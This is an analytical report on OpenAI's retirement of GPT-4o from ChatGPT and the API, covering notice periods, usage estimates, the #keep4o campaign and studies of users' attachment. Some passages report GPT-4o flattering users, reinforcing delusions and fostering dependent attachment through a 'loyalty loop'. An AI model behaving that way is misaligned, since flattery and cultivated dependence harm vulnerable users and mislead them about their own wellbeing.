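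OpenAI also promised further work on ChatGPT's personality, creativity and unnecessary refusals. It made a small change to GPT-5.2's tone while users could still compare it with GPT-4o. The larger promise was "a version of ChatGPT designed for adults over 18", with more freedom for users. To prepare, OpenAI had introduced software in most markets to predict whether a user is under 18.

### What became of the adult version

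This promise mattered to GPT-4o's users because many had complained since September 2025 that the safety routing treated adults like children. Altman had announced that October that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, starting in December. OpenAI later moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March, less than six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

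According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers found it hard to make models produce explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about illegal acts, which the engineers struggled to filter out. OpenAI's age prediction system was wrong for about 10% of users. If that error rate was the same for all ages, the system would have let in about one minor in ten. Some investors expected little profit from the feature relative to the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

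OpenAI's advisers worried that sexual conversations would encourage unhealthy emotional attachment. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on such attachments and on explicit chats before deciding, as AFP also reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult version still had no launch date in September 2026. OpenAI may well have meant what it wrote in January. But it had offered people attached to GPT-4o the prospect of a freer ChatGPT, then shelved the erotic part, partly out of concern about attachment.

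### What changed on 13 February

*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026) noted in an update that afternoon that GPT-4o had disappeared from the "Legacy Models" menu by 3 p.m. Eastern time. Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model wrote any further replies. The model they get depends on when they return, because OpenAI keeps replacing its models. By the middle of 2026, a conversation begun with GPT-4o continued in GPT-5.3 Instant or, for harder questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The newer model can read GPT-4o's earlier replies but may not write in the same style.

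Custom GPTs switched automatically too. Their owners kept the instructions they had written, which they might have spent months adjusting to GPT-4o. Customers on OpenAI's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer. OpenAI did not say why. Organisations had probably built tools on the model and needed time to test replacements, but the same was true of some individual subscribers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* is also confusing, because it begins with a notice that GPT-4o is no longer available, then lists it among the available legacy models.

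Voice conversations and image generation continued because they run on separate models with a base similar to GPT-4o's. Subscribers could therefore still speak to a related model, but they could no longer exchange text messages with the version they knew.

### How many people 0.1% was

OpenAI did not specify whether its 0.1% figure referred to daily or weekly users. Daily users is the more natural reading, but OpenAI usually publishes weekly numbers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed daily users and used an estimate of 100 million, which gave about 100,000 people.

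That estimate is too low. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Each of them used ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so it averaged at least 900 million ÷ 7, or about 129 million, users a day. The daily number is probably much higher, since many people use ChatGPT on more than one day a week. So 0.1% of daily users was somewhere between about 129,000 and 900,000 people.

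Most ChatGPT users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because it had been available only to paying users since August. In the same post, OpenAI counted more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, or more than 59 million in all. For the last column of the table, I assume that half of them open ChatGPT on a given day. That share is a guess, because OpenAI has not published one.

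| What OpenAI may have counted | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of all 59 million paying users | Share of paying users active that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 million daily users (the minimum) | 129,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 450 million daily users (half the weekly number) | 450,000 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |

These shares are rough because they combine a daily count of GPT-4o's users with subscriber totals that include people who rarely log in. The totals also date from four weeks after the 0.1% figure. The 50 million may include people on plans cheaper than $20 a month, who could not select GPT-4o. For a lower estimate of those who could, *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of about 35 million paying subscribers in July 2025. If half of those were active each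 day and 900,000 people chose GPT-4o, the share was about 5%. The number who used GPT-4o in a given week would be higher than the daily count, because some people used it only occasionally.

The #keep4o movement called the 0.1% figure "statistical gaslighting" because its denominator included some 800 million people who had no access to the model. The objection is sound, since even if all 59 million paying users had chosen GPT-4o every day, they would have made up only 6.6% of weekly users. But only a small minority of the people who could select GPT-4o did so.

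PiunikaWeb (2026) cited an unnamed report from October 2025 in which 47% of paying users gave GPT-4o as their main reason for subscribing. That would be more than 23 million of the 50 million consumer subscribers, yet at most 900,000 people chose the model on a typical day. The 47% figure is hard to believe unless the survey mostly reached GPT-4o's fans.

OpenAI had made the model inconvenient to use. Subscribers had to find it in a submenu for every new chat, so anyone who forgot, or didn't know it was there, got GPT-5.2. Routing may have lowered the figure too. Rerouted messages would not have counted towards GPT-4o if OpenAI counted the model that answered. Even if it counted the model that users selected, some users may have given up on GPT-4o because of the switching. In a survey of 604 people by the #keep4o movement, 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said routing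 had made it harder or impossible to use. The campaign surveyed its own community, so the percentage does not apply to subscribers generally.

For these reasons, the figure can indicate how many people cared enough to seek out GPT-4o, but not how many would have preferred it in a blind comparison or if it had still been the default. Opening a submenu takes a few seconds, and people who felt they depended on the model had a strong reason to do it. Few subscribers did, although the figure doesn't measure how much those few stood to lose.

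GPT-4o was not necessarily wasting hardware. If 129,000 people each sent an assumed 20 messages a day, the model would receive about 30 requests a second. The little-used models at Alibaba Cloud received fewer than 0.2 requests a second for each GPU they occupied. OpenAI could have kept some chips busy with GPT-4o, even if it had better uses for them.

### The reason OpenAI left out

In the week of the retirement, the Wall Street Journal reported a reason that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. According to its article, republished by To Vima, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer models. The Journal attributed this second-hand account to unnamed people briefed on the decision.

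OpenAI's staff had publicly raised concerns about GPT-4o before its retirement. In a livestream in late October, Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but he promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. In November, an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as Roon called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, VentureBeat reported. He later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument. In the week of the retirement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that newer models had guardrails against "bad attachments", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)* (2026). She said that if a user asked whether to leave a spouse, the newer models would go through the pros and cons but decline to decide.

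OpenAI's treatment of other models suggests that low use was not its only reason for retiring GPT-4o. It kept o3 and GPT-4.5 available to paying users, behind a settings page, until at least May 2026. OpenAI has not published usage figures for either, but GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and, given its placement, probably had few users. It would have been an obvious model to retire if OpenAI had only wanted to drop costly, little-used ones.

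The retirement was probably partly routine, since OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, and none of them had a comparable reputation for harm. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in the API and gave business customers seven more weeks with it in custom GPTs, so it probably didn't consider the model too dangerous for anyone to use. Any safety concern may have been mainly about people confiding in ChatGPT at home.

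The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have wanted to retire GPT-4o because of the harm but waited until few enough people used it. Its public reasons would then be true but incomplete. OpenAI had an obvious motive to omit the harm, since families were suing over deaths they blamed on GPT-4o and their lawyers could have quoted any admission. That OpenAI omitted it for this reason is an inference, weakened by the fact that Altman had already spoken of harm in October.

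Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, told the Journal that OpenAI should have acted sooner. Lawyers in the cases said their lawsuits had forced the decision, but the Journal's sources did not say this. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the newspaper that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 15 months, so it would probably feature in most cases even if it were no worse than other models. Some users said it had helped them, including Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

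### Fifteen days' notice

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August before any retirement, without saying how much. The fairest standard for judging the notice is how much OpenAI gave other users around the same time.

| Who lost access, and to what | Approximate notice |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscribers, GPT-4o | 15 days |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, GPT-4o in custom GPTs | 64 days |
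| Developers, chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | Three months |
| ChatGPT subscribers, GPT-5 | Three months |

By that standard, OpenAI broke the promise. Fifteen days is less than one monthly billing period, and subscribers got about six times as long to prepare for losing GPT-5, a model users were far less attached to. Turley had said in August that he wanted to give the kind of warning developers receive. The notice was an improvement on the August removal, which came with no warning, but a small one for anyone who needed to rebuild a way of working.

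OpenAI could have defended the short period on safety grounds, because each extra week would have kept vulnerable users talking to a model it considered risky. It did not mention harm in its post, so it could not make that argument there.

OpenAI is less clearly at fault for its statement of November 2025. When it told developers that chatgpt-4o-latest would end in February, a spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the API. VentureBeat reported that the company had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The statement was accurate and made no commitment. Still, subscribers who had heard Altman's assurance two or three weeks earlier could reasonably have concluded that the model would stay in ChatGPT for some time.

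The #keep4o movement alleges that OpenAI had already decided to remove GPT-4o and concealed this to keep subscribers through the holidays. The ChatGPT and API removals fell within four days of each other. This timing is equally consistent with OpenAI planning both in November and with it noticing in January that the API version was about to end and choosing the same week for ChatGPT. No published evidence shows when OpenAI decided.

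### Petitions, cancellations and home-made replacements

Users revived a Change.org petition from the previous year. It grew from just over 13,000 signatures on 2 February to 21,900 on 17 February, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* That is an average of nearly 600 new signatures a day. Anyone could sign, with or without a subscription, but the total remained far below even the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users.

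The campaign also reached Altman during his live appearance on the TBPN podcast on 6 February, when a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more". Some users were also angry at OpenAI's staff. According to the campaign, one employee invited people to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach on the day of the retirement. Anger and grief spread well beyond English-speaking users, and The Free Press Journal, citing WIRED, described mourning among users in China.

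Another petition, *OpenAI should not discontinue ChatGPT model 4o*, warned that the retirement would drive away many paying subscribers. The #keep4o movement called for a mass cancellation on 13 February unless OpenAI restored the model, released its weights and apologised. Two weeks later, OpenAI said January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. New subscriptions can offset them, so tens of thousands of people may have left without visibly affecting the total.

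Quiroz-Gutierrez describes other users who set up their own version of GPT-4o through the API, with GPT-4o itself helping to train the replacement. Such a program runs on the user's computer, but the model still runs on OpenAI's, so the company can end access at any time. Within days of the retirement, OpenAI ended API access to the version closest to ChatGPT's, and home-made versions then had to use an older snapshot. The Guardian reported that users could transfer a companion's memories and quirks to other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, but that users said nothing compared to GPT-4o.

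### Why OpenAI did not reverse this time

On 12 February, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described the removal as "likely for good", and GPT-4o has not returned to ChatGPT since. OpenAI has not explained why it did not reverse the decision, so the reasons have to be inferred from what had changed since August.

Far fewer people protested in February than in August, but those who did were more devoted. In August, OpenAI had removed the default model and several others overnight, on a day when GPT-5 was malfunctioning, which angered people who cared about usage limits or workflows as well as those who loved GPT-4o. By February, OpenAI had raised the limits, and most subscribers had used newer models for six months. According to the Journal, OpenAI staff knew that some users would be upset and discussed how to announce the retirement respectfully.

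Losing them would have cost OpenAI little. If all 900,000 people in the highest estimate had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $216 million a year, or about $31 million using the lowest estimate. According to rough second-hand figures, ChatGPT added about 433,000 paying subscribers a week from July to February, so it could have replaced even the larger group in about two weeks.

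The lawsuits probably made a second reversal riskier than the first. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, the Raines had not yet sued. By 13 February 2026, a judge had coordinated the lawsuits in California's state courts, and one of them concerned a man who died after the model's return. If OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back again, later plaintiffs could have argued that it did so knowing what earlier families had alleged.

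## What users said they lost

The campaign to keep GPT-4o produced tens of thousands of public posts, and several researchers have tried to count the different objections. They found grief for a companion, trouble at work and anger at losing a choice, often mixed together. Some people at OpenAI and elsewhere took users' devotion to GPT-4o as a sign that the model was unsafe.

### The first nine days

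*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studies 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. The posts came from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it. About 40% are replies, most often to Altman.

Two researchers read every post and applied ten labels, though well over half of the posts received none. By Lai's count, about 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence on the model, 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% expressed both. One person called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and its sudden removal a huge blow. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

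In this sample, attachment was a much more common theme than work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7% of the sample, received the label for productivity and automated tasks. Most of the rest of the 13% were labelled "personal relevance", which Lai defines as feeling valued, confident or understood, so the 13% does not mainly represent people who needed GPT-4o for their jobs. The 27% for attachment may be too low. The most common label, for treating the model as more than a tool, applied to 489 posts, but the attachment total is only 402, so it must omit some of them.

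### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai suspected that unhappy users became protesters when they felt that OpenAI had taken a decision away from them. Psychologists call it reactance when people try to regain a freedom they feel someone has restricted. To test the idea, Lai used a computer to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" and "forced", and for the language of rights, such as "democracy", "voice" and "consent".

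The search found about 83 posts that mentioned lost choice. Of these, 23 (27.7%) also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Posts that mentioned lost choice were therefore nearly twice as likely to mention rights (risk ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The link is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and words of grief or betrayal.

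A more dramatic figure is much less reliable because it comes from only 31 posts. Of those posts, which used coercive wording such as "forced" or "dictated", 16 (51.6%) also used the language of rights. The rate was 14.6% in the 41 posts that mentioned lost choice explicitly but without coercive wording, about the same as in the rest of the sample. Lai calls the jump suggestive. A few prolific people could account for much of it, since ten accounts wrote 28.1% of all the posts.

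The search also missed most of the relevant posts. Lai's error rates imply that human readers would have seen some loss of choice in about 665 posts, and that the word list matched only about one in ten of these. Nearly 600 of them were therefore in the comparison group, which is why Lai treats the results as lower bounds.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. Lai meant to keep the two lists separate, but the published examples include "removed without consent" in one and "consent" in the other, so a single phrase may have counted toward both. The ideas also overlap, since complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

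The campaign overstated these results. In a press release of 10 February, #keep4o (2026) said that Lai had proved the uprising "mathematically predictable" and that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. But Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already using the campaign's hashtag, and did not measure who joined.

### Eight months of posts

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. This collection excludes replies but covers the safety routing and the final retirement as well as the first removal. Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, but a smaller group may have posted more often, so the peak doesn't show that more people were protesting than in August.

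GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts using Wu's written definitions. It first excluded 4,427 that were too fragmentary to interpret, such as a lone "exactly", leaving 57,419. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Main reasons given | Posts | Share of the 22,879 posts with a reason |
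|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of replies | 7,002 | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 6,448 | 28.2% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% |

The 8,403 posts about trust and relationships make up 36.7% of the posts that gave a reason, but 14.6% of all the posts that GPT-4o mini could interpret.

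Keeman and Keeman suggest that research on AI companions supports reading the protest as grief over a replaced model, not as a rational assessment of lost capability. Wu's figures only partly support this reading. In many posts, users described a relationship with GPT-4o, but in many others they objected to the newer models' replies or to how OpenAI had treated its customers. About a third of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason. Practical and emotional reasons also overlapped, since 63% of the posts about personalised help and shared history also mentioned trust or a relationship.

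Wu counted demands separately. Of the 57,419 posts, 27,560 made at least one, and a post could again count more than once.

| Main demands | Posts | Share of the 27,560 posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 12,748 | 46.3% |
| Restore or maintain access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 20.8% |
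| Give users control over model choice | 5,463 | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 3,563 | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 3,371 | 12.2% |
| Provide fair notice and adequate replacements | 3,203 | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use | 976 | 3.5% |
| Compensate users or provide other redress | 311 | 1.1% |

Demands for accountability slightly outnumbered demands for access, but this does not show that people cared more about explanations than about getting the model back, because Wu's rules did not count a hashtag as a demand on its own. A post that called OpenAI dishonest and added "#keep4o" counted only as a demand for accountability, although the hashtag is a call to keep the model. It is safer to conclude that many people wanted more than access. Few people demanded compensation or the release of the model's weights, though the release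 of the weights later became a larger part of the campaign.

Wu has not finished checking the coding. Five AI models and one human researcher have independently recoded the reasons given in 200 posts. Wu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the six main reasons, the human's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, which is good enough to trust the broad pattern but not small differences between categories. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands in the same way, and doing so might erase accountability's narrow lead over access. Wu plans to recode the whole collection if another model proves more suitable.

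### Japanese and English posts

Hiroki Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* compares 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August 2025. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito classified 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as expressing emotional attachment or dependency. Japanese users wrote more about losing someone, while English speakers also protested, joked and insulted the company.

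Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to see themselves more through their relationships with others, but the study did not test this. The gap could also exist because Japanese and English speakers use X differently, or because the searches found different kinds of user. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" rather than a campaign hashtag, so the English figure is not directly comparable with Lai's 27%.

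The classification is uncertain too. Naito and GPT-5 Thinking each sorted the posts and disagreed about 27 of the 150, often over sarcasm and memes in English. Naito then settled the disputes alone. The reported kappa of 0.82 looks like a mistake, because 82% is the share of posts on which they agreed, and kappa should be lower because it corrects for chance agreement. Nearly a third of the English posts were classed as "other". If all of those had expressed attachment, the English share would have been 70%, not far below the Japanese one. That assumption is extreme, so some of the gap is probably real, but 150 posts from two days cannot establish a difference between two cultures.

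### What it means to lose a chatbot

The closure of the companion app Soulmate in September 2023 is a useful comparison. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the app stopped working. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death.

Users knew what they had been talking to. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, they told Banks something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Syracuse University's School of Information Studies reports that a few users were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Banks warned that people may grieve without support if others refuse to recognise their loss.

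Most of the Soulmate users coped by saving their companion's personality and recreating it on another platform. This makes sense to someone who thinks of the companion as a character that any good model can play, but it doesn't help someone who believes, as Rui's user did, that the companion exists only in one model. Lai argues that many GPT-4o users thought this way, so they could not imagine taking their companion elsewhere and their only option was to pressure OpenAI.

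The argument is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that Soulmate's users had nothing to campaign for because Soulmate was gone, whereas OpenAI was still running GPT-4o and could restore it. Some GPT-4o users also moved their companions to other services in 2026. They would be hard to find in these studies, since people who have settled in elsewhere have less reason to post "#keep4o".

Changing a chatbot can hurt its users even if the app remains available. In 2023, the companion app Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play, and many users no longer recognised their companions. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes research that found the share of negative Reddit posts rose for nearly a month afterwards. In a survey, users who felt their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. ChatGPT may have had a similar effect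 when it reopened GPT-4o conversations with GPT-5, because the old messages were still there but the new replies sounded like someone else's.

### Who posts under a hashtag

The percentages in these studies are shares of posts rather than of people. In Lai's sample, 208 of the 381 accounts posted once, and one posted 79 times. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged nearly ten posts each. If the most active campaigners were also the most attached, attachment would look more common than it was among all participants.

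The hashtag also selects people by their opinion. Few people who preferred GPT-5 would have written "#keep4o". The samples also leave out people who quietly missed GPT-4o for a week and those who stopped using it after a bad experience. Wu's 6,270 accounts over eight months would be less than 5% of even the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users in January 2026, and some of the accounts may not have belonged to users. Lai did not filter out automated accounts, and Wu could not collect deleted posts.

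People also write differently in public, without necessarily lying. Users trying to persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision have a reason to describe their loss as vividly as possible, while those ashamed of loving a chatbot may talk about workflows instead.

These studies show the range of complaints much better than they show how common those complaints were among ChatGPT's users. Estimating that would require a survey of randomly chosen subscribers. The studies are still strong evidence that the campaign was not only about romantic companions, and that some users saw the removal as a violation of their rights.

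### Whether devotion was a warning sign

The OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued in November 2025 that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of a problem with the model. VentureBeat describes the reasoning as a "loyalty loop", in which people used the model more as it soothed them, and became more likely to defend it as they used it more. In this account, GPT-4o pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement, without the model having planned it.

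*The GPT-4o Shock* argues that once many people are attached to a model, whether or not they are unwell, its maker has less freedom to change or remove it, even for safety reasons. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, despite its own concerns about emotional dependency, supports this. But OpenAI still retired the model in February 2026, while the campaign was at its busiest.

The inference from devotion to harm is much weaker. People would also campaign to keep a good family doctor. We would expect devotion whether GPT-4o had helped its users or made them dependent, so we can't infer which happened from the devotion alone. The argument is also nearly impossible to disprove, because anyone who objects to it counts as further evidence for it. The tests in which GPT-4o flattered users and reinforced delusions are far better evidence of danger, and they would be just as worrying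 if nobody had campaigned for the model.

However, roon's argument weakens one common defence of GPT-4o. OpenAI's training rewarded replies that people liked, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the model helped them.

### The users' reply

Campaigners answer that calling their attachment unhealthy is stigmatizing. The #keep4o campaign says that many neurodivergent and disabled people used GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" to a world they find hard to navigate. It also accuses OpenAI of hypocrisy. When the company launched GPT-4o's expressive voice in 2024, Altman posted the single word "her", which the campaign takes as encouragement to treat the model as a companion. But OpenAI later described such bonds as a danger.

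The complaint about stigma is largely fair, because grief doesn't show that someone was ill. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be an expected response, and even a consumer protection issue, with extreme risk confined to rare cases such as delusional attachment. The charge of hypocrisy is also reasonable, but it doesn't make the model safer. If OpenAI encouraged bonds that harmed some people, it had more reason to retire the model and more responsibility to the people the retirement would upset.

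In an August 2025 post reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Altman wrote that it is bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT less but feels unable to. This is a better test than how strongly people felt, because it would distinguish a person who gladly talks to a chatbot every evening from one who keeps trying to stop. Researchers cannot apply it to posts from a campaign, since few people would mention in them that they had tried to quit.

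Users can argue from autonomy without proving that GPT-4o benefited them. The campaign's website, Keep4o, claims that paying users have a right to know and a right to choose, and adults are generally free to keep habits that others consider unwise. This is a good argument for giving proper notice and for telling users when another model is answering. It is less persuasive as a case for keeping GPT-4o indefinitely, because a right to choose among a company's products does not oblige the company to keep making a particular one. The argument is weakest for children and for people whose judgement the conversations may have damaged.

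The #keep4o campaign cites a survey of its own community and more than 1,070 testimonials as evidence that GPT-4o benefited users. It says that 75% of users reported more human connection and 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. The campaign also compares the size of the improvement with that from antidepressants.

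These people's accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey's numbers don't, because people whom GPT-4o had harmed were unlikely to answer a survey run by a campaign to save it. The comparison with antidepressants is especially poor. Trials of those drugs compare patients with others who receive a placebo, whereas the survey's respondents reported their own improvement, and the campaign mentions no comparison group. In one testimonial, a user credits GPT-4o with ending five years of irritable bowel syndrome in two weeks, which should make readers cautious about the other benefits people attributed to it.

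Independent research makes some benefit believable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps can make people less lonely, but it did not study people who had relied on GPT-4o for a year. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues reviewed research on the harm of losing an AI companion in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) and found only 14 suitable studies. Users in those studies described sadness, insomnia and isolation, but the evidence came mostly from self-reports rather than clinical diagnoses. The reviewers could not establish that the loss had caused the distress.

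Even clear evidence of distress would not settle the dispute, because each side would cite it as support. Campaigners would say that OpenAI had hurt people by taking GPT-4o away, while roon could say that the model had made them dependent. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) separates the decision to end a service from how a company carries it out. It argues that ending a service is often necessary but becomes traumatic when a company cuts people off without helping them through the change. By that reasoning, OpenAI may have been right to retire GPT-4o and still have treated its most attached users badly.

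The most useful evidence would come from a study that followed the same people before and after they lost the model. If they became less lonely and saw more of their friends after a few difficult weeks, that would support roon's suspicion. If they were still worse off a year later, the users' account would look much stronger. OpenAI was in the best position to run this study in February 2026, since it knew who was still choosing GPT-4o and when they would lose it.

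## The API shutdown and the campaign for GPT-4o's weights

After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI continued to sell access to it through the API. It had told ChatGPT users that the models it was removing would "continue to be available in the API", without saying for how long. Eight months later, on 14 October 2026, it announced that the last two GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. By then, some campaigners had gone from asking for GPT-4o to be available in ChatGPT to asking for the model's weights, or at least a promise that OpenAI would not delete them.

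### The versions and their dates

OpenAI is ending the API versions of GPT-4o in three steps. The last column shows the minimum notice for each kind of model under OpenAI's current policy.

| API version | Announced | Shutdown | Notice | Current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | Three months | Three months |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Six months | Six months |
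| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Three months | Six months |

OpenAI first removed chatgpt-4o-latest, which had been developers' only way to use the GPT-4o of 2025. VentureBeat gave the final day as 16 February and reported that API customers used the model relatively little compared with the GPT-5.1 models. Customers also had a financial reason to switch, since GPT-4o cost twice as much as GPT-5.1 for input text.

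Every version of GPT-4o left in the API dated from 2024. The November 2024 snapshot is the closest to what ChatGPT users remember, because OpenAI never released any later version as a dated snapshot. OpenAI may well still have the weights of those later versions, but no customer can request them.

In April 2026, OpenAI emailed developers a list of 29 models it was shutting down, including the original May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. In the email, which is posted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice*, the company said it wanted to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". One developer replied that shutting down models people had relied on for years achieved the opposite. Another said they would rather move to Mistral or Chinese models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. A third complained about the loss of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had offered as a warmer successor to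 GPT-4o, and called the model "a proven assistant behavior" that newer models had not fully preserved.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the last two snapshots. It is cheaper per token than GPT-4o, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), but by default it reasons before answering, which can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older software. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published in early December, still listed the January date.

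### Three months' notice instead of six

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as the chat versions, get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. The company reserves the right to give less notice when "safety or compliance concerns" require it.

GPT-4o's August and November snapshots were generally available models, so under the ordinary rule of six months' notice they would have run until 14 April 2027. OpenAI gave them three months' notice instead, and gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini the same in the same announcement. Every other general-purpose text model on its list of upcoming shutdowns got six months, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. GPT-5.3-Codex also got six months, although OpenAI could have ended that coding variant after three.

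Digital Matters noticed the discrepancy within a week and found no reason in OpenAI's entry. The safety exception fits the facts poorly. It could apply to GPT-4o, whose potential for harm OpenAI officials had found difficult to contain, according to the Wall Street Journal. But the other three models had no comparable reputation, and OpenAI had already left GPT-4o in the API for eight months after removing it from ChatGPT. All four models could have shared a compliance problem, though nobody has reported one. A wish to free up hardware would explain the grouping better, but the policy makes no exception for that.

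So OpenAI either broke its own six-month minimum or used the exception without saying so. The harm to most developers is modest, because three months, even over Christmas, is usually enough to test a replacement. That is about six times the notice ChatGPT subscribers received. The greater damage is to the policy, since customers who build on a current model can no longer count on six months' notice.

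### What may still run after January

Some customers have fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training a copy further on their own examples, perhaps to answer support questions in a company's style. OpenAI hosts these copies without releasing their weights, and it will shut down each one along with the GPT-4o snapshot it was trained from. Customers keep their examples but will have little use for them at OpenAI, which has been closing its self-service fine-tuning since May 2026. The last customers lose the ability to start new training on 6 January, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down. One developer in the forum thread had pleaded for the fine-tuned models in particular, saying that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" on them.

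OpenAI tells developers that "in some cases" they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning hardware reserved for them. This would answer the objection that an old model wastes chips, because the customer would pay for the chips even when they sat idle. Anyone interested has to ask the sales team, since OpenAI lists no price on the page and does not say whether GPT-4o qualifies. A large company might manage it, but someone who used to pay $20 a month almost certainly could not.

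Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, sets its own retirement dates. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire all three dated versions of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's final date. Private DevOps, a company that manages cloud systems, warned customers that Microsoft would not extend the deadline. Microsoft would move many customers to a newer model automatically, but requests from those who had opted out of upgrades, or who had reserved capacity, would fail.

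On the June schedule, Azure customers can run fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 snapshot until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's shutdown. Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) had earlier given the end date as March 2027 in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, and said that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with such models.

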